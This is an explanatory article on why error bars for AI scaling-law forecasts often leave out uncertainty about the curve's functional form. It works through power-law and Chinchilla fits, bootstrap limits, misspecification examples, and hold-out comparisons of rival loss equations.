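# Uncertainty from the choice of curve in AI scaling forecasts

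## What does an error bar on a scaling forecast measure, and what does it leave out?

A scaling law in AI is a fitted relation between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. Companies rely on scaling laws because nobody can afford to find the best design for a very large model by trial and error. They train a series of small models of different sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they have in mind. Forecasters similarly fit curves to the past capabilities of AI systems over time and extend them into future years. Some of these forecasts are a single number, while others include an error bar, which usually assumes that the curve has the right shape.

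### Loss, scale and the two standard equations

Performance here mostly means *loss*. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text, so lower is better. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. A large, well-trained model has a loss of around 2.

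Three quantities describe scale: N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model); D, the number of training tokens; and C, the training compute, in floating-point operations. For ordinary dense language models C is roughly 6ND. The simplest scaling law in common use is a power law with a floor:

L = E + A C^(-b)

E is the floor, the loss that the curve approaches but never goes below. The excess loss, L − E, falls along a straight line with slope −b when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. Ten times the compute multiplies the excess by 10^(-b), and halving the excess takes 2^(1/b) times the compute, or 1,024 times as much when b = 0.1. The straight line covers a finite range of scale, and its slope can differ between experimental regimes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the power law as a local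 empirical regularity.

The other standard equation keeps parameters and data apart:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The equation is called the Chinchilla form, after a model that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained in 2022. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted it to 240 of the original runs, which they reconstructed from a published chart, and got E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, these constants give a loss of 1.97, made up of a floor of 1.817, 0.082 from the limited size of the model and 0.075 from the limited data. The original, unrounded constants from Hoffmann's team give a loss of 1.92, with a floor of 1.69. The two fits therefore differ by 0.05 in the loss they give for this model and by more than twice as much in the floor.

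### From fitted runs to a band around the forecast

To make a forecast, a forecaster chooses a functional form, fits its constants to the available runs, and evaluates the fitted equation at a larger scale. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe this procedure in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* and observe that most existing methods give only a point estimate, with no statement of uncertainty.

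An error bar on a scaling forecast may be a confidence interval or a prediction interval. A confidence interval is a range for something fitted, such as a constant in the equation or the height of the curve at a given scale. A prediction interval is a range for a new observation. It is wider than the confidence interval for the curve at the same scale, because training runs scatter around the curve even when the curve is exactly right. Changing the random seed, for example, shifts the loss a little. This scatter can account for most of the interval's width. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) computes 95% prediction intervals for benchmark scores, and their width comes mainly from variation in single results and much less from uncertainty about the fit.

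Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, draw a textbook case. They fit a power law to synthetic pilot runs, extend it to a larger compute budget and surround it with a 90% band that flares towards the forecast. The caption describes the band as "conditional on the floor and power-law model". Once the floor is fixed, the task reduces to drawing a straight line through points, with u = log C on one axis and the log of the excess loss on the other. For n runs with average position ū and scatter s², ordinary regression gives

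variance of the line at u* = s² [ 1/n + (u* − ū)² / Σ(u_j − ū)² ]

variance of a new run at u* = s² [ 1 + 1/n + (u* − ū)² / Σ(u_j − ū)² ]

The first formula gives a confidence interval, and the second gives a prediction interval. The band in the example is a confidence band because it is for the mean. Suppose there are five runs, a factor of ten apart, from 10^18 to 10^22 operations, and the forecast is for 10^24. The bracket for the line equals 0.2 at the middle of the data and 1.8 at the forecast. The band's width is proportional to the square root of the bracket, so the band is three times as wide at the forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that the extrapolated log-loss is a weighted sum of the observed ones, with large weights on runs far from the centre, so the end runs affect the forecast most.

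These formulas all assume a straight line. The band widens because the true slope might be somewhat steeper or shallower than the fitted one. Its width doesn't account for the possibility that the line bends at 10^23, or that the floor is 1.7 rather than the 1.8 the analyst assumed. If the excess over this particular floor follows a single power law from the smallest run to the forecast, bands built this way will contain the true average 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the 90% is not guaranteed. Zhao and Ren add that estimating the floor introduces further uncertainty, which is linked to uncertainty in the slope.

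For curves that do not reduce to a straight line, researchers mostly use the bootstrap, which estimates error by refitting the curve many times instead of using algebra. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 runs at random from their 240, with replacement, so some runs appeared more than once and others not at all. They refitted the equation to this resampled data set, recorded the constants, and repeated the process until they had 4,000 sets. The spread of the 4,000 values of a, about 0.02, is the standard error of a. It shows how much the estimate depends on which runs happened to be in the sample. It leaves out uncertainty about the choice of equation, because all 4,000 fits use the Chinchilla equation.

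Some papers state what their intervals are conditional on. *M3* (2026) fits the Chinchilla form to 20 losses from models of financial market activity and reports a 90% interval of 0.281 to 0.485 for the parameter exponent. It notes that the interval is conditional on the assumed form and the grid of sizes, and that it leaves out run-to-run variation because each configuration ran only once. Intervals with the same confidence level can measure different kinds of uncertainty, depending on what is resampled. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) keeps the fitted laws fixed and bootstraps only the held-out test runs, so its interval measures how much the error score depends on which runs are in the test set.

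### Doubt about the constants can be large by itself

Even when the equation is fixed, the uncertainty in a forecast can be large, and it is not a solved problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for all the sets of constants that fit a ladder of runs about equally well. On synthetic data, two power laws with misfits within 1% of the best possible differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss, at 300 times the scale of the training data. On four published ladders, fits at least as good as the one the standard procedure returned differed by factors of 14 to 146 in compute. Part of that second range is avoidable, because the standard procedure had not found the best fit and its misfit was 2% to 180% above the minimum. Both results are ranges of near-equal fits with no probabilities attached, so they are not 90% intervals.

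Computational errors can also make an interval too narrow. Hoffmann's team gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how fast the best model size grows with compute, about fifty times narrower than the one Besiroglu and colleagues found. The optimizer had stopped too early, in the original fit and again in each bootstrap resample, which left the constants close to their starting values. When fitted properly, the Chinchilla form agreed with the two other methods in Hoffmann's paper, so the form did not cause the error.

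### Structural uncertainty

Parametric uncertainty is doubt about a curve's constants when its form is assumed correct, while structural uncertainty is doubt about the form itself. This distinction predates AI scaling laws. *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1987) proposed a programme of work on structural uncertainty, and *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) developed it at length. ("Model" in these titles means a statistical equation.) Draper divides every such equation into structural assumptions and parameters that have meaning only once the structure is in place. He argues that researchers commonly use the data to pick one best structure and then treat it as certain. Searching for a structure is evidence that they were unsure of it, but the final interval doesn't include that uncertainty.

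One example from scaling research is *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares a power law plus a floor with a curve that has two power-law terms. A criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra constants favours the first, simpler curve, and the 95% intervals come from 1,000 bootstrap refits of that curve alone. Preferring the simpler curve is reasonable with six data sizes and three seeds at each. But so few points are weak evidence against the other curve, and the intervals don't account for the possibility that it is correct.

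Chatfield (1995), in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, made the stronger claim that uncertainty about a model's structure is likely to be more serious than other sources of uncertainty, which statisticians had studied far more. He added that one of its effects is to make prediction intervals too narrow. He was judging statistical practice in general, so whether the claim holds for a given scaling forecast has to be tested. The factors that Mlodozeniec and Frei report are a reason not to assume that it does.

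There is an exact way to keep the accounts. Let several forms be in play, each with a weight w_i for its credibility (where the weights should come from is a separate problem), a forecast m_i and a variance v_i around that forecast, and let m̄ be the weighted average of the forecasts. Then

total variance = Σ w_i v_i + Σ w_i (m_i − m̄)²

or in words, the average variance within forms plus the variance between the forms' forecasts. An analyst who fits one curve and quotes its prediction interval has reported a single v_i, one piece of the first sum, and has set the second sum to zero. A confidence interval holds less again, because v_i includes the scatter of single runs. The total need not exceed the v_i that the analyst happened to quote, since other forms may have smaller variances of their own. Draper mentions a case, Darwin's measurements of plant heights, in which admitting more structures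 could leave less uncertainty about the answer. When the forms fit the data equally well and then part company, however, the second sum grows with the square of the distance between them.

Draper's main example is the price of oil. In the early 1980s, a working group convened at Stanford ran ten sets of econometric equations under twelve scenarios for the coming decades. Its reference scenario implied a price of about $39 a barrel in 1986, with 90% limits of roughly $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper later weighted all twelve scenarios and added a predictive error for each forecast. Of the resulting total variance of 895, 354 came from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between the sets of equations, and 178 from predictive error within a given scenario and set. A forecast from one set of equations under one scenario would therefore have included, on average,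 only a fifth of the total variance. Draper had the benefit of hindsight and chose the predictive errors himself, yet the actual price still fell just below the 1% point of his widened distribution, which was $14. The identity counts disagreement only among the listed candidates, so a possibility that nobody listed has a weight of zero.

### Wrong form, later break, changed recipe

The functional form may be wrong even within the range of the data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) shows three flaws in the Chinchilla form: it predicts infinite loss as data run out, cannot represent overfitting, and does not distinguish fresh data from repeated data. When the form was fitted to the Chinchilla grid without the most compute-intensive tenth of the runs, its error on those runs was about 2%. On a toy image-recognition task that included tiny data sets and many passes over them, its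 error was about a third. Across 200 bootstrap refits on that task, the error, measured in log loss, stayed between 0.328 and 0.334, so the refits agreed closely even though all of them were badly off. An analyst can at least hope to detect this kind of error through a trend in the residuals or a hold-out test.

A break beyond the data is harder to account for. The fitted form may describe every run so far but fail at some larger scale, where the slope changes. Lee and colleagues point out that when a curve ends in a flat stretch, the loss may have reached its lowest value or may still drop steeply later. Their forecasting method is trained on artificial curves, many of them with breaks, and its intervals can reflect some of this uncertainty. But if a curve is still falling at the last observation, they assume it won't break again, because they argue that almost anything could happen otherwise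 and the intervals would be too wide. Even an interval designed to allow for several shapes therefore depends on the last stretch of the curve continuing.

The error bar also leaves out changes to the recipe, meaning the architecture, data, optimizer and training settings that stay fixed while scale varies. Bryant and Liu state that a fit holds for only one recipe, because its constants absorb the effects of all those choices. Zhao and Ren note that changing the optimizer or the data can change the curve itself. The old forecast may then be right for the original recipe but not for the model that developers actually build. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), logistic and broken power-law forecasts of benchmark accuracy got worse as the test runs departed further from the original settings, and they failed on new architectures. Forecasts over calendar time are the most exposed to this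 problem, because developers keep changing their recipes and the trend that the forecaster extends already includes the effect of past changes.

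## Why does an interval computed under one curve come out too narrow?

An analyst can fit the wrong curve to good data and still get stable constants. The constants converge to the values that bring the curve closest to the data, and each extra run reduces the uncertainty in those values. The usual intervals measure only that uncertainty. They leave out the error at the target scale that comes from using the wrong curve, and more runs over the same range do not reduce that error.

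### A power law fitted to losses that have a floor

Suppose the true scaling law is

L = 1.5 + 1.5 C^(-0.15)

with C counted in multiples of the smallest run's compute. Four runs, each ten times larger than the one before, have losses of 3.00, 2.56, 2.25 and 2.03, with no noise at all. The analyst leaves out the floor and fits a pure power law, L = A C^(-b), which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Least squares gives L = 2.96 C^(-0.0563).

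| Compute C | True loss | Fitted power law | Truth relative to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.96 | +1.4% |
| 10 | 2.56 | 2.60 | −1.4% |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.28 | −1.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.03 | 2.00 | +1.4% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 1.36 | +24% |

Most people would accept a fit that misses by 1.4% at worst. A thousand times beyond the largest run, it misses by 24%.

The 95% prediction interval comes from the regression formula for a new run. Measured in factors of ten, the runs sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the target sits at 6, which is 4.5 from their average. The formula therefore multiplies the residual variance by 1 + 1/4 + 4.5²/5 = 5.30. The residuals, measured in the natural log of the loss, have a standard deviation of 0.01954. With only two degrees of freedom (four runs minus two fitted constants), the 95% multiplier from Student's t distribution is 4.303. The half-width is 4.303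 × 0.01954 × √5.30 = 0.194 in log units, so the interval for the loss runs from 1.12 to 1.65. The true loss, 1.69, is just above it.

The interval nearly works, but for a bad reason. The formula treats the 1.4% misfit as random scatter, then multiplies it by 4.3 because four runs give little information about how large random scatter is.

If the analyst has ten copies of each run, the fitted line and the forecast of 1.36 don't change. But there are now 38 degrees of freedom, the multiplier drops to 2.02, the bracket drops to 1.43, and the interval shrinks to between 1.31 and 1.41. The true value, which was 4.8 standard errors from the forecast, is now 12.9 away. Real repeats would scatter instead of matching exactly, but their averages would approach the same four losses, and the fit would approach the same wrong line.

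A confidence interval for the curve does even worse than the prediction interval. It narrows from 1.14–1.62 with four runs to 1.33–1.38 with forty, and its width keeps shrinking towards zero around 1.36, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. The prediction interval stops narrowing at about 1.32–1.40 because it also allows for the scatter of single runs. In this case, that scatter is entirely the curve's misfit within the data, which is far smaller than its misfit at the target.

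The gap arises because the fitted exponent, 0.056, reflects only the slopes within the data. On logarithmic axes, the true curve falls with a slope of 0.075 at the smallest run and 0.039 at the largest, but the forecast depends on the slope beyond the largest run, which drops to 0.017 at the target.

### What the constants converge on

The general version of this result is more than forty years old. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) studied maximum likelihood, the method that picks the constants that make the observed data most probable, when no choice of constants makes the assumed form true. The estimates still converge to a well-defined limit, though it may not be the quantity the analyst wanted. White credited Berk and Huber with first studying whether the estimates converge.

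Econometricians call the limit the pseudo-true value. *Model Selection* (2019), a set of lecture notes, defines it as the set of constants θ* that minimises

∫ f(y) log [ f(y) / g(y; θ) ] dy

where f is the true probability density of the data and g is the assumed one. The integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. As the sample size n grows, the estimate approaches θ* with an error that shrinks like 1/√n, just as it would approach the truth if the form were right.

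For least squares, the pseudo-true slope is the slope of the best straight line through the population the runs come from, so it depends on where the analyst places the runs. If the four runs in the example had been placed 100 times higher, from C = 100 to C = 100,000, the fitted exponent would have been 0.035 instead of 0.056. An exponent that depends on the range of the runs in this way is unlikely to be a constant of nature.

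One can split the error of the forecast in two. Write m(x; θ) for the assumed curve, x* for the target scale and θ̂ for the estimated constants. Then

truth − forecast = [ truth − m(x*; θ*) ] + [ m(x*; θ*) − m(x*; θ̂) ]

The second bracket comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as runs accumulate, and it is the only one a confidence interval covers. The interval leaves out the first bracket, which is the gap between the truth and the best version of the wrong curve. In the example, that gap stays at 0.218 in log loss however many runs are added.

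White also offered a correction, which statisticians still use. The standard error formula assumes that two matrices are equal, one built from the curvature of the likelihood and the other from the variability of its slope. They can differ when the form is wrong, and White's more general formula doesn't need them to be equal. He also used the difference between them to test for a wrong form. Scaling researchers could use both the formula and the test, but the corrected interval is still valid only for θ*, which is the wrong target.

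A Bayesian analysis has the same weakness. Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, using equations for the voltage of a heart cell. They generated artificial recordings from one published set of equations and fitted eight constants of a rival set to them. The fit was excellent, and the fitted equations also predicted the cell's behaviour at twice the original pacing rate, a test that researchers in the field commonly accept as validation. The team then used the fitted equations to predict the effect of a drug that blocks 75% of one potassium current. The equations predicted that the cell would fail to reset at all, but the true response was a modest lengthening of each heartbeat's electrical pulse. The 200 predictions they drew to show the uncertainty were too close together to tell apart by eye.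 When they fitted the correct equations to the same recordings, the constants came back close to their true values and the drug prediction was accurate.

Doubling the pacing rate was a poor test because the result barely depended on the part of the equations that was wrong. A scaling forecast can similarly pass a test at twice the compute even if its curve is wrong at a thousand times the compute.

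### Why the bootstrap does not help

Every bootstrap refit uses the same curve, so all the refits share its error. The 95% intervals in *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), for instance, come from 1,500 refits of one scaling law.

A least-squares line through any resample with at least two different scales is a weighted average of the lines through its pairs of points, so its forecast can't exceed the highest forecast from any pair. In the four-run example, the highest forecast from any pair is 1.49, from the two largest runs, so no resample can reach the true value of 1.69.

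*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes another version, a "wild" bootstrap that works on the residuals. The researchers kept the fitted curve, flipped the sign of each residual at random, added the residuals back and refitted the same power law, which included a floor. They did this 4,000 times for some of the curves. With the pure power law in the example, the procedure has only sixteen possible outcomes, one for each pattern of signs, and all sixteen forecasts lie between 1.29 and 1.43. Randomizing the signs also removes the pattern in the residuals, which was the only evidence of a problem.

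Bryant and Liu reject the bootstrap for forecasting because its interval shrinks as an experimenter adds points to the grid, and because it misses both the scatter of new observations and any systematic offset from using the wrong functional form. They instead build prediction intervals from their curves' errors on larger runs left out of the fit.

### The warning in the residuals, and how noise hides it

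The residuals in the example are positive, negative, negative and positive, in that order. The true losses lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, as happens when a straight line is fitted to a curve with a floor. Random scatter would not produce this pattern on average. Zhao and Ren recommend checking for such trends, using repeated seeds and holding out pilot scales before committing a larger budget.

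A hold-out test makes the misfit easier to see. A pure power law fitted to only the first three runs predicts a loss of 1.94 for the fourth, but the actual loss is 2.03. This 4.5% error is three times the largest residual in the full fit, and it appears only a factor of ten beyond the fitted data. An analyst who saw it would have good reason to distrust a forecast that extends a factor of 1,000 beyond the data.

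Noise can hide the bow in the residuals. The size of the bow can be measured by adding the first and last residuals, subtracting the middle two and halving the result. In the example this gives 0.028 in log loss, or about 2.8%. If the line were correct, this measure would average zero, with the same standard deviation as a single run. With run-to-run noise of 1%, a conventional test at the 5% level would detect the bow about 79% of the time. With noise of 2%, it would do so about 28% of the time, and most analysts would see nothing wrong. Both figures assume that the analyst knows the noise level. If the noise has to be estimated from the same four runs, fitting a curve with a bend leaves one degree of freedom, and the test is close to useless.

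Repeating runs with different seeds fixes this, because the spread among them measures noise without assuming a curve. Four runs at each scale would restore the 79% detection rate at 2% noise. The forty exact copies above made the interval too narrow, but they also reveal the fault, since they agree perfectly with one another and all miss the line. The interval formula doesn't use that agreement.

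When residuals are smooth or correlated, *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term, a flexible correction on top of the fitted equation. This helps within the range of the data, but Lei and colleagues caution that it may not work far outside that range, where there are no data to constrain the correction. They also found that if the correction is flexible enough, almost any constants in the equation will fit, because the correction can absorb what is left. Even residuals with no pattern are weak evidence about the target scale, because they can't reveal a break beyond the largest run.

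### The correct form can give a much wider interval

With run-to-run noise of 1%, again known in advance, including the floor makes the 95% confidence interval at the target more than three times as wide, and the interval then contains the true value. The pure power law typically gives an interval of 1.30 to 1.41. The correct form, with its floor estimated from the same four runs, gives roughly 1.50 to 1.87 by the standard linear approximation.

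The interval is too narrow because leaving the floor out of the curve means assuming it is exactly zero. The interval then excludes uncertainty about the floor, which is the constant the data constrain least and the one that matters most to the forecast. An analyst who picks the fit with the narrower error bars will wrongly choose the curve without a floor.

Real floors are hard to estimate too. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted the same form of law to separate samples of 128 runs, at sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but separated further out, because each curve eventually flattens towards its estimated floor, and those estimates varied wildly from sample to sample. The paper advises against trusting such estimates until the losses have begun to level off. This variation is parametric uncertainty, and here the wide spread is correct.

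### Runs at one ratio of tokens to parameters

Weak identification can be far more extreme than this, and experimenters sometimes cause it themselves. It arises when different sets of constants fit the runs almost equally well. Many teams train every model in a ladder at the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, often about 20, because Hoffmann's team found that ratio close to optimal. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show what this does to the Chinchilla form. If D = kN in every run, the equation becomes

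L = E + A N^(-a) + B k^(-b) N^(-b)

Both scale terms are now powers of N. If a = b, the two terms merge into ψ N^(-a), where ψ = A + B k^(-a), and the runs determine ψ but not A and B separately.

If a = b = 0.35 and k = 20 tokens per parameter, the pairs A = 500, B = 1,500 and A = 850, B = 501 give the same loss for every run in the ladder, to within 0.02% of the excess loss. Both predict an excess loss of 0.73 for a model with a billion parameters. If that model is trained on 200 tokens per parameter instead, the first pair predicts an excess loss of 0.52 and the second predicts 0.66.

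In practice the exponents are close but not equal, so the runs separate A from B only weakly. Kricheli's team measure this with the condition number, which compares the combination of constants that the data determine most precisely with the one they determine least precisely. When all the runs share a single ratio, the condition number for A and B grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. Hoffmann's published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, differ by 0.06, and 1/0.06² is 278. The exponents from the 2024 refit of the same data, 0.348 and 0.366, differ by only 0.018, which raises the figure to about 3,100. These figures show only how the condition number grows, because they omit a factor that depends on the experimental design. In the Kricheli team's own experiments, which used 14 model sizes, the condition number for the Chinchilla form was between 1,000 and 10,000, and the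 confidence interval for A was about ten thousand times as wide as the one for ψ.

Training at widely spaced ratios of tokens to parameters can fix this fault. Kricheli and colleagues derive a quick screen for whether a design's ratios are far enough apart. Twenty runs pass if ten are at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 400, but fail if the higher ratio is only 100. The screen is approximate, and the second split also passes under an exact calculation on ten of their model sizes. They applied the screen to 24 published designs, and 11 passed. Hoffmann's grid, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed comfortably. A team that has already trained all its models at one ratio can fit the merged equation, which is well determined, and use it for forecasts at that ratio.

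They also tested the idea with about 1,900 small language models, of 5 to 77 million parameters, trained on five text collections. A narrow design used twelve ratios between 1 and 5, and a varied design crossed ten model sizes with twelve data sizes, so the ratio varied widely. They fitted four scaling laws to each design and compared the forecasts on the same held-out runs. Forecasts from the varied design had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. Curves fitted to the narrow design matched their own training runs better, with an R² (the share of variation the curve accounts for) of 0.985 against 0.953, but did worse on the held-out runs, with 0.837 against 0.932.

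The varied design's 97.3% win rate comes from 1,500 comparisons, made up of 50 combinations of text, law and training epoch, each refitted from 30 random starting points. Each pair of model size and data size had a single training run, so the percentage doesn't account for run-to-run noise, though the varied design did have the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. The proof covers only designs with a single ratio, whereas the losing design had twelve. The varied design won 98.7% of comparisons when the held-out runs lay away from the narrow range of ratios, but 72.1% when they lay along it. On ten public collections of training runs, some with much larger models, varied subsets of equal size won only half the time at the team's standard threshold. The algebra holds at any scale, but it is still unclear how much the remedy helps with large models.

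The choice of design can change a practical conclusion. On Wikipedia text, one Chinchilla fit to the narrow design implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, while the matching fit to the varied design implied C^0.68. Even the second result is suspect, because its fitted floor was zero, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed.

### A wide interval is not evidence that structural doubt is in it

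The width of an interval computed under a fixed functional form reflects only how weakly the runs determine the constants, which has no necessary connection with whether the form is right. A wide interval is therefore not necessarily a cautious one, even though Hoffmann's implausibly narrow interval came from a computational error.

In the worked example, the interval was wide because there were only four runs, and adding runs narrowed it without removing the error. A ladder at one ratio produces very wide intervals for A and B, and adding a second ratio far from the first will shrink them whether or not the loss follows the Chinchilla form at larger scale. Training at both ratios therefore improves the estimates of A and B but does not change the chance of a break at a hundred times the compute.

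Of the four laws that Kricheli's team tested, the one with the best-determined constants on these designs also had the largest gap in accuracy between the narrow and varied designs. It was the equation that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2020, which has no floor. On one text collection, its fit to the narrow design had an R² of 0.51 on the held-out runs, against 0.91 for the varied design. Kricheli's team attribute that error to bias in the fitted form, not to poorly determined constants.

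## How far apart do rival loss curves fall when extrapolated?

Researchers have proposed more than half a dozen smooth equations for the loss of a trained model. Several of them agree to within about 1% on the runs they were fitted to. When extrapolated to ten thousand times the compute, published fits to one set of runs differ by about 9%, and fits to another set differ by close to 30% at a similar target.

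### The equations and what each one assumes

A pure power law, L = A C^(-b), implies that the loss approaches zero as compute C grows. Adding a floor E lets the curve level off above zero, but the excess over the floor still follows one power law at every scale. The Chinchilla form, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, adds the assumption that parameters N and training data D affect the loss separately, so doubling the data from a given starting point lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one.

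The equation that Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020 does not treat them separately:

L = [ (N_c/N)^(a/b) + D_c/D ]^b

N_c and D_c are fitted constants. Because of the outer exponent, the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. The equation has no floor, and it uses b for two purposes: b sets how fast the loss falls with data and also how strongly size and data interact. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, gave the interaction its own constant, k, and restored the floor:

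L = E + ( A/N^a + B/D^b )^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla form. With k below 1, extra data helps a large model more than a small one.

The Farseer equation, from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, is more flexible:

L = U(N) + V(N) · D^(-W(N))

U, V and W each have the shape exp(p N^q + r) with their own p, q and r, which makes nine constants. At a fixed model size, the loss is a power law in data with a floor, but the floor, coefficient and exponent all change as the model grows. Li's team chose the exponential shape from a short list of transformations because it fitted their own runs best. The final fit does not reflect this search over structures, which is the kind Draper warned about.

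Two other equations put a ceiling on the loss. The loss of a model that has learned nothing, L0, is known in advance, and no sensible curve should go above it. Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed one such form, M4, in 2022:

L = E + (L0 − E) / (1 + (x/x_c)^c)

Here x is a single measure of scale, such as parameters, data or compute, and x_c is the scale at which the curve turns over. Bryant and Liu kept the ceiling but used all the inputs together:

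L = E + (L0 − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = A/N^a + B/T^b + G N^g/D^d

D now counts distinct training examples, and T counts all the examples seen, including repeats. The last term grows with model size and represents overfitting. When h is small and overfitting is negligible, the equation reduces to the Chinchilla form.

### Three forecasts from the Chinchilla runs

Some of these equations have published constants, so their predictions can be compared far beyond the data they were fitted to. The table uses three fits to the runs reconstructed from the Chinchilla paper. The first is the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla form by Besiroglu's team. The second comes from *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), which fixes both exponents at 1/3 and fits only the other three constants. The third is Bryant and Liu's saturating form. Putting each model's size and data into the fitted equations gives the losses.

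| Parameters and training tokens | Chinchilla form | Exponents fixed at 1/3 | Saturating form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 billion, 15.8 billion (middle of the data) | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.57 |
| 10 billion, 200 billion (near the top of the data) | 2.13 | 2.12 | 2.10 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla itself) | 1.97 | 1.95 | 1.89 |
| 1 trillion, 20 trillion | 1.88 | 1.84 | 1.72 |
| No limit on either (the floor) | 1.82 | 1.76 | 1.46 |

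The three equations give almost the same loss in the middle of the data and differ by about 1% near the top. At 10,000 times the compute of the second row, their predictions are 0.16 apart. The Chinchilla form puts a model of that size only 0.06 above the lowest loss it allows at any scale. The saturating form predicts a loss of 1.72 for the same model, which is below that minimum.

The low forecast comes from the term meant for overfitting. These runs never repeat data, so T equals D and the term acts as a second power law in data, with an exponent of only 0.18. Bryant and Liu report that it makes up 64% of h at the centre of the grid. Because the term falls so slowly, it is still well above zero at the largest run, so the fit predicts more improvement beyond that run and a lower floor.

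The intervals for the floor vary even more than the estimates themselves. *Neural Scaling Universality* gives 1.762 ± 0.003, which excludes all the other estimates, while Bryant and Liu's 95% bootstrap interval runs from 0.42 to 1.88, which includes them. Part of the gap in the table therefore comes from parametric uncertainty within the saturating form, whose constants these runs determine poorly. An analyst using that form would at least see a wide interval for the floor, but fixing the exponents would make the interval very narrow by removing most of the fit's flexibility.

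The divergence is larger on the Farseer grid, a public collection of about 400 runs by Li's team. Videau and colleagues fitted both the Chinchilla form and Skaling to it. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, their constants give a loss of 0.88 under the Chinchilla form and 0.89 under Skaling. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the forecasts are about 0.55 and 0.39. The constants are rounded to about two digits, which could move these last figures by a few hundredths. The fitted floor, E, is 0.45 in the Chinchilla form and 0.03 in Skaling. Videau's team do not believe that the true floor is near zero. They explain that k and E can stand in for each other, because a k below 1 slows the curve's decline at large scale, as a high floor does in the Chinchilla form. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data can't distinguish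 the two effects.

### Hold-out errors on nine data sets

Larger runs can show which forecast was closer. Bryant and Liu refitted six equations to nine data sets, leaving out roughly the tenth of runs in each that used the most compute, and then predicted those runs. They trained the models for four of the sets themselves: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-100), a fluid-flow simulation (Darcy) and short children's stories (TinyStories). The other five are published language-model grids, named here after their sources.

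The table gives the typical error in the logarithm of the loss, so 0.02 means the predicted loss is off by about 2%. Each figure is the median over 200 bootstrap refits. Niklas Muennighoff's equation is the Chinchilla form with N and D replaced by "effective" amounts that stop growing as a model sees the same data again. The sixth equation, a smoothly broken power law, did about as well as M4 throughout.

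| Data set | Chinchilla form | Muennighoff | M4 | Farseer | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.331 | 0.335 | 0.295 | 1.363 | 0.127 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.156 | 0.091 | 0.125 | 0.621 | 0.083 |
| Darcy | 0.322 | 0.195 | 0.404 | 0.343 | 0.169 |
| TinyStories | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.331 | 0.127 | 0.183 |
| Chinchilla | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Muennighoff | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.060 |
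| Gadre | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Porian | 0.098 | 0.083 | 0.112 | 0.084 | 0.063 |
| Farseer | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.104 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

On the Chinchilla runs, the bootstrap range of the error is 0.016 to 0.027 for the Chinchilla form and 0.058 to 0.080 for M4. The gap between the two equations is wider than either range, so refitting one equation to resampled runs would not show how large the other's error is. However, an analyst could reject M4 without any larger runs. The version in the table uses only the amount of data, not the size of the model, and its error on the runs it was fitted to is already 0.064, against 0.018 for the Chinchilla form.

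The comparison with the saturating form is more troubling because it shows that two equations can fit the data about equally well and still have clearly different errors on runs just beyond it. When fitted to all the Chinchilla runs, the saturating form has an error of 0.014 on them, slightly lower than the Chinchilla form's 0.018. On the held-out runs, the saturating form's error is 0.008, with a range of 0.005 to 0.012, while the Chinchilla form's is nearly three times as large and the ranges don't overlap.

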